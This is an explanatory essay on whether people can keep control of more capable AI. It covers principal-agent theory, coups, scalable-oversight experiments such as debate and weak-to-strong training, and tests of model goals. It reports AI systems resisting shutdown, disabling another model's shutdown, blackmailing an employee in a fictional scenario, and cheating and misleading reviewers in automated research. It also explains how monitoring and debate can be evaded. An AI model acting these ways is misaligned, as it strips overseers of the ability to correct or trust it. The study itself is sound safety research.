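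| What helps | Among people | With a human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rough parity | A supervisor can usually follow what a subordinate is doing | The system may be far above human level at some skills |
| Numbers | Everyone else outnumbers the plotters | Copies could outnumber people |
| Shared needs | Everyone needs food, sleep and other people | It needs chips and electricity, which people still supply |
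| Slow action | A plot takes weeks or months, so others may notice | It could do months of planning in days |
| Legible motives | People mostly want familiar things and often hide it badly | Training may produce goals that nobody recognises |
| Mortality | Even a tyrant dies eventually | Software can run from backups indefinitely |
| Threat of sanction | Wrongdoers risk prison, dismissal or disgrace | People can switch it off or retrain it, if it can't prevent this |

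Sanctions work only together with monitoring. Suppose an accountant could steal $10,000 and keep it, but would lose a job worth $100,000 to her if her employer found out. If she thinks only about money, she gains by stealing if the chance of discovery is below 10%. Her employer can raise that chance with more audits, or make the job more valuable by paying her better. Neither would deter an agent with nothing to lose, or one that could tell when nobody was checking.

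### Agents who know more than their employers

Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. Principal-agent theory covers what happens when the two want different things and the agent knows or does things the principal can't see.

Shareholders have to control managers who know far more about the company than they do. Gresham College (2024) describes two remedies, regular financial reports and the threat of a takeover. The threat arises because a badly run company becomes cheap to buy. Neither remedy is fully reliable. Enron published fraudulent accounts, and the chief executive of RJR Nabisco spent company money on himself before he lost the firm in a takeover.

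Contracts alone can't solve the problem because nobody can foresee every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the resulting gaps with gaps in the goals designers give AI. A worker moving boxes will walk around a vase that his contract doesn't mention, because he knows what customers expect and how a court would rule. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes might knock it over.

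In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) applies both the economic theory and the law of agency to AI. He argues that the usual remedies, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may not work well on agents that act very fast and make decisions people can't interpret.

The economist Robin Hanson is less worried. His Overcoming Bias post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* responds to a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which people gradually lose influence to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals. Hanson accepts that a principal may lose more to agents as they do more valuable work, but he expects the benefits to grow too. He knows of no research finding that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else being equal. Economic models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, yet they typically predict modest losses.

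Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied that these models weren't built for a large gap in intelligence, because they usually assume that the principal, like the agent, reasons perfectly. After a long search and conversations with specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasoned less well than the agent. Most models also assume that courts will enforce the contract and that the principal knows everything the agent could do, which rules out a catastrophe the principal never thought of. The models also leave out what agents do with their earnings, so they don't count the harm if an employee buys a gun with her wages and shoots her employer.

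Hanson considers this a generic excuse for ignoring a large literature, and thinks people who expect AI to be radically different should have to show why. He is right that intelligence alone hasn't been shown to cause problems in delegation. But his list of what makes agents harder to manage includes hidden information and easy coordination between agents, and copies of one AI system might have a lot of hidden information and coordinate easily.

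Hanson also imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers, and doubts that the child would be worse off with more capable ones. English history has examples on both sides. Henry III became king at nine, and his regent, the famous knight William Marshal, defeated an invasion for him. Edward V became king at twelve, and within three months his uncle and protector had taken the crown as Richard III. Advisers have overthrown many adult rulers too, so a few deposed children don't prove that a gap in ability makes betrayal more likely. A capable adviser can be very useful or very dangerous, depending mostly on his loyalty and on who else could stop him. A child ruler also grows up, which closes the gap in ability.

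### When armed subordinates remove their rulers

Armies are a more worrying precedent than companies, because soldiers can overpower the people who give them orders. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups by soldiers or other insiders between 1950 and 2010, and 227 of them succeeded. Milan Svolik found that insiders staged the coups that removed about two-thirds of the 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008.

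The plotters didn't need to be more intelligent than the rulers they removed. They had weapons and an organisation, and they acted when enough other soldiers would go along. According to the political scientist Naunihal Singh, a coup is largely a problem of coordination, since most officers want to be on the winning side and avoid fighting each other. Plotters therefore rush to seize broadcasting stations and announce that they have already won.

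Careful selection and training don't always prevent rebellion. Egypt's sultans bought boys as slaves and raised them to be loyal soldiers, called Mamluks. In 1250 a new sultan began replacing his father's Mamluks with his own men. The soldiers who stood to lose their positions killed him, and Mamluks then ruled Egypt for more than 250 years.

Many countries have gone for generations without a coup, even though their armies could easily defeat the civilian government. Soldiers there mostly believe civilians should be in charge, and expect other soldiers to believe it too. Their obedience depends on their values at least as much as on force. This is encouraging for AI only if developers can instil similar values in it and check that they have succeeded.

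### Bosses, babies and apes

The AI researcher Yann LeCun often points out that the cleverest people are rarely in charge. Scientists work for managers and politicians who are less intelligent than they are, and most have no wish to take over. LeCun thinks the desire to dominate is separate from intelligence, so engineers could build clever machines that lack this desire.

Some evidence suggests that greater intelligence gives people only limited power over others. Grace cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average intelligence, and notes that elected representatives are only slightly smarter than average. Money, allies and trust also matter, and an AI might start with little of each.

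But an employee who wants to take over a company has to get past its owners, its bank, the courts and her colleagues, as well as her boss. Many of those people are as clever as she is. The comparison therefore shows that a group can control a somewhat more intelligent individual, but it is much weaker evidence that people can control a group of machines that are all more capable than the people around them.

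Large companies are a better comparison, because they can do things no individual could, such as design an airliner. Grace argues that the usual case for AI catastrophe also implies that companies should have destroyed the world, since their goals differ from most people's. Governments restrain companies, with mixed success. But companies consist of people, who can refuse orders, talk to journalists or go to prison.

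The newsletter Understanding AI predicts that machines will take over tactical decisions while generals and chief executives keep the strategic ones. One of its readers objected that this assumes AI will never be better at strategy. Generals who keep the formal right to decide still have little control if they can't tell good plans from bad ones and approve whatever the system recommends.

Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of AI, says he knows of very few cases in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. His main example is a baby, whose cry can get its exhausted mother out of bed several times a night. He has suggested giving AI something like a maternal instinct.

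A baby can influence its parents because evolution gave them a strong desire to look after their children. But the baby can't correct its parents' mistakes or stop them from moving to another country, and parents constantly overrule children for the children's own good. An AI that cared for people in this way might treat them very well, but that would be successful alignment, and people would have little control if the alignment failed.

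The standard example of a species in the power of a more intelligent one is the chimpanzee, which survives only because humans allow it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith writes that chimpanzees, if they had the choice, should be careful about building humans. He also notes an important difference: people will shape many aspects of how AI systems develop. Chimpanzees didn't train or test the first humans, and they had no way to switch them off.

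The comparison also exaggerates what individual intelligence can do. Grace points out that a genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the world. Humans dominate other apes mainly because they share knowledge and build on it over generations, so a single AI slightly more intelligent than a person wouldn't automatically dominate humans as humans dominate chimpanzees. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. But AI systems can learn from the knowledge humans have accumulated, and Grace expects them to be better than people at absorbing it and at working together.

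### Many copies at high speed

AI systems could become too numerous and too fast for ordinary supervision even if none were more intelligent than a person. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a human-level system at ten times human speed, so that each year they do as much work as 100,000 people. If each reviewer can check the work of 20 people, 500 reviewers can check only a tenth of the output. Checking all of it would take 5,000.

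If running costs then fell to a quarter each year and the company spent the savings on more copies, the same reviewers would cover 2.5% of the work after one year and about 0.6% after two. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the last decade's computing trends continued for another decade, then for every AI instance developers can run today, they could run more instances than there are people.

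Checking a tenth of the work is still useful. If reviewers choose at random, a harmful project that needs 20 separate pieces of work has an 88% chance of having at least one of them reviewed. If reviewers recognise the harm only half the time, the chance of catching it is 64%. At that rate, a harmful act that takes a single piece of work has a 5% chance of being caught. The system also does ten days of work for every day a reviewer spends checking it.

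Copies of an AI may also find it easier to conspire than people do. Suppose each member of a human plot has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. With 50 members, the chance that nobody does is about 8%. If the members are instead 50 copies of one AI that always make the same choice, with the same 5% chance of reporting, the chance that none does is 95%. Real copies might make different choices because they see different information, but a flaw in one is likely to be in all of them.

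Copying also helps overseers. Developers can put a system through the same situation a thousand times, make small changes and restore an earlier version if something goes wrong. No employer can do this with a person. The tests are less useful if the system can recognise them as tests.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre writes that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people and form larger and more effective groups.

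### A company with a very slow boss

Aguirre develops this argument in *Control Inversion* (2025), where he claims that superintelligent AI agents would absorb power, not grant it. In Clark's summary (*Import AI 435*, 2025), Aguirre imagines a human chief executive who operates at one-fiftieth of her company's speed. When she sleeps for eight hours, nearly 17 days pass for her staff. A one-hour meeting with her takes them more than two days, and her week's holiday lasts almost a year for them.

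Her employees don't have to dislike her to work around her. They have customers to serve and problems to solve, and waiting for her approval would ruin the business. With good intentions, they gradually transfer her decisions to people who can make them in time. She may still be in charge officially. Aguirre thinks a superintelligence would do the same to people, and that whoever built it first wouldn't control it for long.

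This is a convincing account of how people could lose control without a rebellion, but a slow overseer can keep control of a fast system if the system has to stop and wait. American stock exchanges, where computers trade far faster than any person could follow, automatically pause trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% before late afternoon. People wrote that rule in advance, so nobody has to react at a computer's speed. It works because a fall in share prices is easy to measure and traders can't override the pause. A similar rule for AI would need an equally clear warning sign and a pause that the AI couldn't get around. A company that paused its AI for every important decision might also lose business to one that didn't.

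### Whether authority needs comparable minds

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Tony Rost, 2026) argues that theories of legitimate government assume that rulers and the people they govern have roughly comparable minds. Citizens must be able to understand the reasons for a decision, judge its results and challenge it. This has always been possible to some extent, because every government has consisted of humans.

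Central banks show how people can oversee experts who know more than they do. A bank publishes its reasoning, its leaders answer questions from politicians, and politicians can eventually replace them. If its explanations are poor, the other checks can still work. Rost argues that all these checks would fail together if the gap in ability were large enough, because each requires overseers who can judge the bank's performance for themselves.

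Using several checks can catch far more mistakes when the checks fail independently than when they fail for the same reason. Suppose three checks each miss a fifth of serious mistakes. Together they miss only one in 125 if they fail independently, but one in five if they all fail for the same reason.

Rost's example of a ruler who accepts limits is the Roman dictator. In an emergency, the Senate could give a dictator full authority for up to six months. Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in 458 BC and resigned after sixteen days. He lived among people who expected him to step down and could make him regret staying in power. The limit was fragile even among humans, and by 44 BC Julius Caesar was dictator for life.

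Rost is more concerned about AI reasoning that people couldn't follow even if they could see all of it than about reasoning that is hidden only because people lack the tools to read it. Better engineering could fix the second problem. People might still judge a system they couldn't follow by its results, as they judge a weather forecaster without understanding meteorology. But a forecaster can't change the weather to match the forecast, whereas an AI that managed an economy might influence both the results and the statistics people used to judge them.

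One objection is that Rost defines superintelligence as something people can't understand, then tests it against theories that require people to understand their rulers, so it was bound to fail. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests. That answers the objection that nothing could pass, but his definition still largely determines the result for superintelligence. Legitimacy also differs from control, since people might have no good reason to accept an AI's authority and still be able to switch it off.

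### Using AI to check AI

Overseers can use AI assistants to do some of the checking. In the illustrative company, assistants that made each reviewer ten times as productive would let the 500 reviewers cover all the work. Assistants can also run as fast as the systems they check, and companies can copy them just as cheaply. Grace similarly argues that the fair comparison is between an AI agent and people with the best available AI tools, which may leave a much smaller gap.

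Rost assumes a single superintelligent authority in his argument, and he accepts that several systems checking one another might avoid some of the failures he describes. Researchers have begun to test AI-assisted oversight with today's models. Such oversight can keep people in control only if at least some of the checking systems report honestly and people can tell which ones do.

Using an AI to supervise other AIs can simply move the problem of delegation. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) considers an AI supervisor that gives tasks to other AI agents and combines their answers. The agents know things the supervisor doesn't, and if they have goals of their own, they may mislead it. The supervisor then has the same difficulty with its agents that people have with the supervisor.

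Rulers who feared a coup often split their armed forces into rival units that watched each other. This made it harder for plotters to coordinate, though it often made the army worse at fighting wars. Developers could similarly use AI checkers from different companies, with different training, so that the checkers would be less likely to share flaws. Developers could also reward a checker for exposing another system's mistakes. But officers in rival units competed for money and promotion that the ruler controlled, whereas two AI systems might both gain more from weaker human oversight than from reporting each other.

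## Experiments with weaker supervisors and stronger models

No superintelligence exists, so researchers study supervision by creating an artificial gap between a supervisor and a more capable system. In some experiments, a small language model teaches a large one. In others, a judge settles an argument about a story that only the debaters have read. These experiments test scalable oversight, methods meant to let a less capable supervisor judge the work of a more capable system.

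In a design called sandwiching, the AI is better at a task than one group of people but worse than a group of experts. The less skilled group tries to match the experts with the AI's help, and the experts' answers show whether the group has succeeded. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simple version in which people chatted with an unreliable assistant while working on difficult tasks. They did much better with the assistant than either they or the assistant did alone.

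### Small models teaching large ones

Developers steer language models largely by rewarding answers that people rate highly. This becomes unreliable once people can't tell good answers from bad ones, for example when a model writes a million lines of complicated code. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the problem at OpenAI by putting a small model in the person's place:

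1. They trained a small model on a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included.
2. They trained a large model on those labels.
3. For comparison, they trained the same large model on the correct labels.

The large model might simply learn to copy the small one's mistakes. The hope was that it already knew a lot about the task from its earlier training, so that even poor labels would be enough to show it what to do. Burns and colleagues measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

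Share recovered = (large model with weak labels − small model) / (large model with correct labels − small model)

In a test with photographs, an old image-recognition network identified 56.6% correctly. A newer model got 64.2% right after training on the old network's labels, and 74.9% after training on the correct ones. Training on the old network's labels therefore closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between the old network and the newer model trained on correct labels, or about 41.5%.

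The main experiments used models related to GPT-4, and training the largest took about 10 million times as much computing power as training the smallest.

| Task | Share recovered with simple training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very wide gaps, and often over 50% for the largest models | Rewarding the large model for confidence in its own answers, which raised the share from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
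| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, but sometimes over 40% when the gap was small | Using models of intermediate size, each teaching the next |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the conversations themselves, which added about 10 to 20 points |

The last task is closest to how developers steer chatbots, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback will probably work poorly on superhuman models unless someone improves the method. None of the improvements they tried worked on every task.

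Training for longer could also reduce performance. When the large model was much stronger than its teacher, it often improved at first and then declined as it learned the teacher's mistakes. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the performance gap on the language tasks, but finding that point required the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this with theory, finding that the result depends heavily on the teacher's quality and that the student should avoid too much training.

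A superhuman model might copy its teachers' mistakes more easily than the models in these experiments did. Larger models copied fewer of their teacher's mistakes, perhaps because they had no practice at imitating small models. But a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing has practised predicting what people will say. If people trained it with their own judgements, it might learn to give the answers they would give, even when it could give better ones.

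The large models had also seen human-level work on many of these tasks during their earlier training, so the weak labels only had to draw on what they had already learned. But no human writing contains examples of superhuman work. The photograph test eases this concern somewhat, because the newer model had learned from images without labels.

### Judging arguments between models

The theorems about debate between AI systems assume optimal play, so they don't settle how well debate works with real models and judges.

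*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used questions that had one right and one wrong answer, all about science-fiction stories. Two debaters who had the full story argued for opposing answers over three rounds. The judge couldn't read the story but could see passages that the debaters quoted, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. In a comparison test, the judge questioned a single adviser, who defended the wrong answer half the time.

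| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | Probably at least 89% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% | About 93% |

Debate therefore brought people close to the accuracy expected of someone who had read the story. People could also tell fairly well when they were right. Accuracy rose to 94% when Khan and colleagues kept only the judgements that people were at least 75% confident in, which were about two-thirds of the total.

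More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, whereas a more persuasive single adviser made them less accurate. The result is encouraging for debate because stronger systems will probably be more persuasive. It suggests that persuasive skill helps the side with the right answer more than the other side, at least when an opponent can reply.

But the genuine quotations may account for most of the judges' success. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that judges in the story experiment did even better with the quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. A judge who can't check the evidence is much easier to mislead, because a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right.

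Kenton and colleagues ran debates on nine sets of questions, which included mathematics, logic, science and pictures. Debate was better than a single adviser who had to defend a randomly chosen answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, the results were less impressive:

- When only the debaters had the relevant article, debate helped every judge except the weakest. Giving the judge the article helped more.
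- When the judge had the same information as the debaters but was a weaker model, debate helped a little or not at all. The weakest judge did better without it.

The second result is more relevant to supervising a superintelligence, which would reason better than its overseers as well as know more. Kenton and colleagues also examined 12 logic puzzles that their strongest judge got wrong. In 11, the judge had made a logical error of its own, and often the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the winner's argument. Debate therefore still depends on the judge's ability to recognise a faulty step when a debater points it out.

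Debate helped judges notice when a model had chosen the wrong answer. When a single adviser could choose which answer to defend, judges tended to believe it whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent to argue against that choice led judges to reject far more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones. That is probably a good tradeoff if the judges' decisions will train the model, because approving a wrong answer would teach the model to repeat it.

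More recent evidence from conversations with people is less encouraging about the advantage of arguing for the truth. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when listeners were unsure, models were as persuasive arguing for false claims as for true ones. False claims did relatively worse when listeners were already confident of the truth, but people gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong. Arguing for the truth also gave models a smaller advantage than it gave people. These results don't refute debate, because an opponent might have exposed more of the falsehoods, but they suggest that judges can't rely on falsehoods sounding less convincing.

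### How success falls as the gap grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how a supervisor's chances depend on the size of the gap. The researchers had language models play four games, each between a supervisor and an opponent. They used the results to calculate a separate rating for each model in each role, with the Elo formula used in chess. They then compared these ratings with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

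They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model was capable enough to play, then rise steadily, then level off once it played as well as possible. A simple counting game confirmed this pattern. In the harder games, how much each side gained from extra ability varied:

- In debate, judges improved with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed about the same.
- In a game where the system plants a hidden fault in a program, extra ability helped the system more than the supervisor checking the code.

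A supervisor might be able to oversee a much stronger system in stages, with each model checking one slightly stronger than itself. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose a supervisor has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable system, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to both game ratings. Against a system 1,200 points more capable, the supervisor would succeed about 1% of the time. With six stages of 200 points, each stage would succeed 76% of the time and all six about 19% of the time, so oversight would still usually fail.

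For each game, Engels and colleagues used the best number of stages and estimated the chance of success when the final system is 400 points more capable than the first supervisor. A model with a lead that large wins about ten out of eleven Chatbot Arena votes.

| Game | The supervisor's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
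| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much safer than the other games, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. Success generally falls further as the gap between supervisor and model widens, although in debate it levels off at about 50%.

The finding that a wider gap between supervisor and model makes oversight harder is more believable than the exact percentages, which deserve little trust. Even the strongest models that planted faults in code won only about half their games against the weakest supervisors, so the 10% estimate must depend on extending the fitted line beyond the models tested. The faults were also often obvious to people, and pretending to escape in a story is very different from escaping.

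Even a low failure rate can add up over time. If each month carried a 1% chance of a lapse in oversight, and any lapse meant losing control permanently, the chance of still having control would fall to 50% in just under six years.

### AI systems that do alignment research

Researchers have begun to give some of this work to AI systems. Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that look for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels, and report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents outperformed human researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applies the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception, agreeing with users who are wrong and obeying disguised harmful requests.

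Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of ten problems for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them on a small model and used the scores to decide what to try next. Their best methods reduced all ten problems, outperformed the untrained model on tests the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

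The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could improve theirs repeatedly. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it was probably luck. The study is better evidence that machines can search through many ideas cheaply than that they are better researchers. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Still, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

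In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the early version's score on that same audit, so the result may exaggerate the improvement. The two models were also very close in ability, so the test provides little evidence about supervising a system far more capable than its supervisor.

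Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In eight cases an agent tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of the cheating they found produced a method that the researchers reported as a success, but the monitoring may have missed other cases. The agents, the reviewers that approved their code and the system that confirmed suspected cheating all ran on the same model, so they may share blind spots.

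### Problems without known answers

Chen and colleagues chose problems that existing tests can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research instead involves vague questions whose answers people can't easily judge. An AI doing this research could sabotage it, or could fail to find a solution, in which case people would at least know they didn't have one. The paper focuses more on honest research that looks convincing but contains a serious mistake that neither people nor AI reviewers notice. People might then build the next system, wrongly believing that they had made it safe.

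The experiments on weak supervisors avoid this problem because the researchers already know the right answers. While improving their methods, Burns and colleagues repeatedly checked them against correct labels, although they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks for a fairer test. If a superintelligence proposed an economic policy, nobody could calculate what share of its ability the training had recovered, or be sure that the judge of a debate had picked the right side. Developers could test a method on questions that people can answer later, such as forecasts, but they would have to assume that it worked equally well on other questions.

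These experiments also depend heavily on the models' cooperation. Khan and colleagues used debaters whose earlier training had encouraged honesty, and the systems in the oversight games opposed their supervisors only because researchers instructed them to. A system with its own goals might do well in tests and fail deliberately when it mattered. If it failed deliberately on one task in 10,000, a random test of 1,000 tasks would miss this about 90% of the time. Engels and colleagues warn that two advanced debaters might also work together to deceive the judge, leaving no opponent to expose the lie.

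## Experiments on models' goals and their response to correction

Supervising a model is harder if it has goals of its own and resists people who try to change them. Researchers have looked for signs of both in current language models.

### Whether a model's preferences are consistent

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' choices were coherent enough to count as values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". They asked each question several times and in both orders, because order and wording can affect the answer.

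They then gave every event x an average value μ and a spread σ, chosen so that this formula matched the model's answers as closely as possible:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ uses the bell curve to turn the result into a probability. If x is worth one point more than y on average and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. The formula predicted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also contradicted themselves less. The largest preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, or the reverse, in less than 1% of sets of three, compared with a quarter for a model that answered at random.

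A model could give consistent answers without having goals, for example by always answering as a typical helpful person would. But the models' preferences also predicted their answers to some other questions. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option over 60% of the time. Larger models also tended to value a situation by how likely it was to lead to something they preferred, which is the basic reasoning behind an instrumental goal.

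Mazeika and colleagues measured the models' willingness to change by asking them about futures in which one of their preferences had reversed. The larger the model, the more it disliked reversals of its strong preferences. This is a mild form of the goal protection that Omohundro predicted. The results gave less support to his prediction about power-seeking, because larger models generally disliked gaining power by force, though a few capable models were exceptions. The models' liking for other kinds of power was moderate and didn't change with size.

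These results cover only what models say about imaginary futures, and nothing happened to a model as a result of its answer. Mazeika and colleagues say that their results don't show models actively resisting changes to their values. They also shifted a model's preferences towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new scenarios.

### Narrow training, broad changes

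Developers can also change a model's behavior by accident. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving people insecure code without warning them. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time. The change didn't appear when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model apparently learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as about code.

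Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it affects answers to a broad range of questions, some much more than others. They could partly predict how well-aligned a model's answer to a question would be after the narrow training from its internal activity on reading that question beforehand. They also tried different training schedules, but found no good way to teach the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere.

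Training a large model on a few thousand examples adds almost nothing to what it knows, so two models with very similar abilities can behave very differently. This is what we would expect from the orthogonality thesis, although a model that gives hostile answers a fifth of the time probably does not have a fixed hostile goal. Because a model's behaviour is so easy to change, a little training might also correct it. But a small mistake in the training data could affect its behaviour in situations its developers never thought to test.

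### Tests of shutdown

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether 13 models would let people turn them off. Palisade gave the models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

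Those runs included no instruction to allow shutdown. When Palisade added one to the user's message, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when Palisade told it to allow shutdown even if this interrupted its work. Its rate fell to 2% when Palisade said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Models also obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that, in one comparison, Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter wording.

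Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction to follow. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they ran each version of a similar test 1,000 times on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to save work before the shutdown.

| What the model knew | Complied immediately |
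|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| It might get a shutdown message and must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown came before every other instruction, and how to do so | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown would come only after it had finished the problems | 100% |

The clarified instructions also removed all resistance in o3 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, in 500 runs each. The last row of the table is the best evidence against a desire to survive, because a model that valued its survival for its own sake would have as much reason to resist after finishing its work as before.

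Even with zero failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%. The researchers accept that resistance might reappear in more runs or in a modified test. They think the danger here is accidents, because people can't write instructions that cover every situation.

One commenter objected that this explanation describes instrumental convergence without naming it. The model had a task, saw that shutdown would prevent it from finishing, and acted to prevent the shutdown. Clear instructions outweighed that reasoning here, but developers can't write instructions for every harmful shortcut a model might find. One of the researchers replied that protecting a single assigned task is much narrower than a general tendency towards self-preservation, for which the test gives no evidence.

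As the commenter says, the theory never required a desire to survive, and Omohundro's chess robot illustrates this. But the researcher is right that the result is weak evidence of what a model would do across many tasks or over a long period. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that letting the models continue would have done no significant harm, so the test can't show that they would resist people trying to prevent a catastrophe.

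Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect other models from shutdown. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for another model it had worked well with. This result fits neither of the earlier explanations well, because the prompts hadn't stressed the importance of finishing a task and the model's own survival wasn't at stake. The model may have been imitating the loyalty people show to colleagues. Such loyalty would be a problem for any plan that relies on AI systems to supervise each other.

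### Blackmail and the charge of role-play

In a 2025 test by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 read a fictional company's emails and learned both that an employee planned to shut it down that afternoon and a secret about him. In the main version of the test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints parts of Anthropic's report, in which the company found at least some willingness to act this way in models from every major provider it tested. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time. Instructions not to do harm reduced the blackmail but didn't end it.

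The scenario resembles a thriller plot, with a deadline, a secret and one obvious way out. The language model was trained on many stories in which a threatened machine fights back, so it may simply have continued this one the same way. Critics led by the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield argued in 2025 that much research of this kind relied on anecdotes and lacked proper control conditions.

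If the models were role-playing, the test would be a poor guide to how often models blackmail people, but a model with access to a real email account could do the same damage while role-playing. How often ordinary work would prompt this behaviour matters more. According to Fortune, Google DeepMind researchers found that scheming to avoid shutdown almost disappeared when they removed language stressing the model's goal, and that companies' real prompts almost never contain such language.

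Benchmarks test models on sets of tasks, so researchers don't have to rely on single anecdotes. In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval, which compares how often different models pursue instrumental goals that nobody gave them. In one case, a model tasked with making money tried to copy itself. Collecting such cases doesn't show what caused them.

### Changing one condition at a time

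*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is the best-controlled study so far. It tested 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces, over 600,000 times in total. Each workplace gave the model a chance to do something its users wouldn't want, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI.

The researchers varied 12 conditions independently and at random. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing its own goals. Examples are a threat to replace the model, a conflict between its goals and people's, and whether anyone would review its actions. The other six included the date and an explicit instruction to avoid misaligned behaviour. If a threat of replacement increases misconduct while everything else stays the same, the threat is probably part of the cause.

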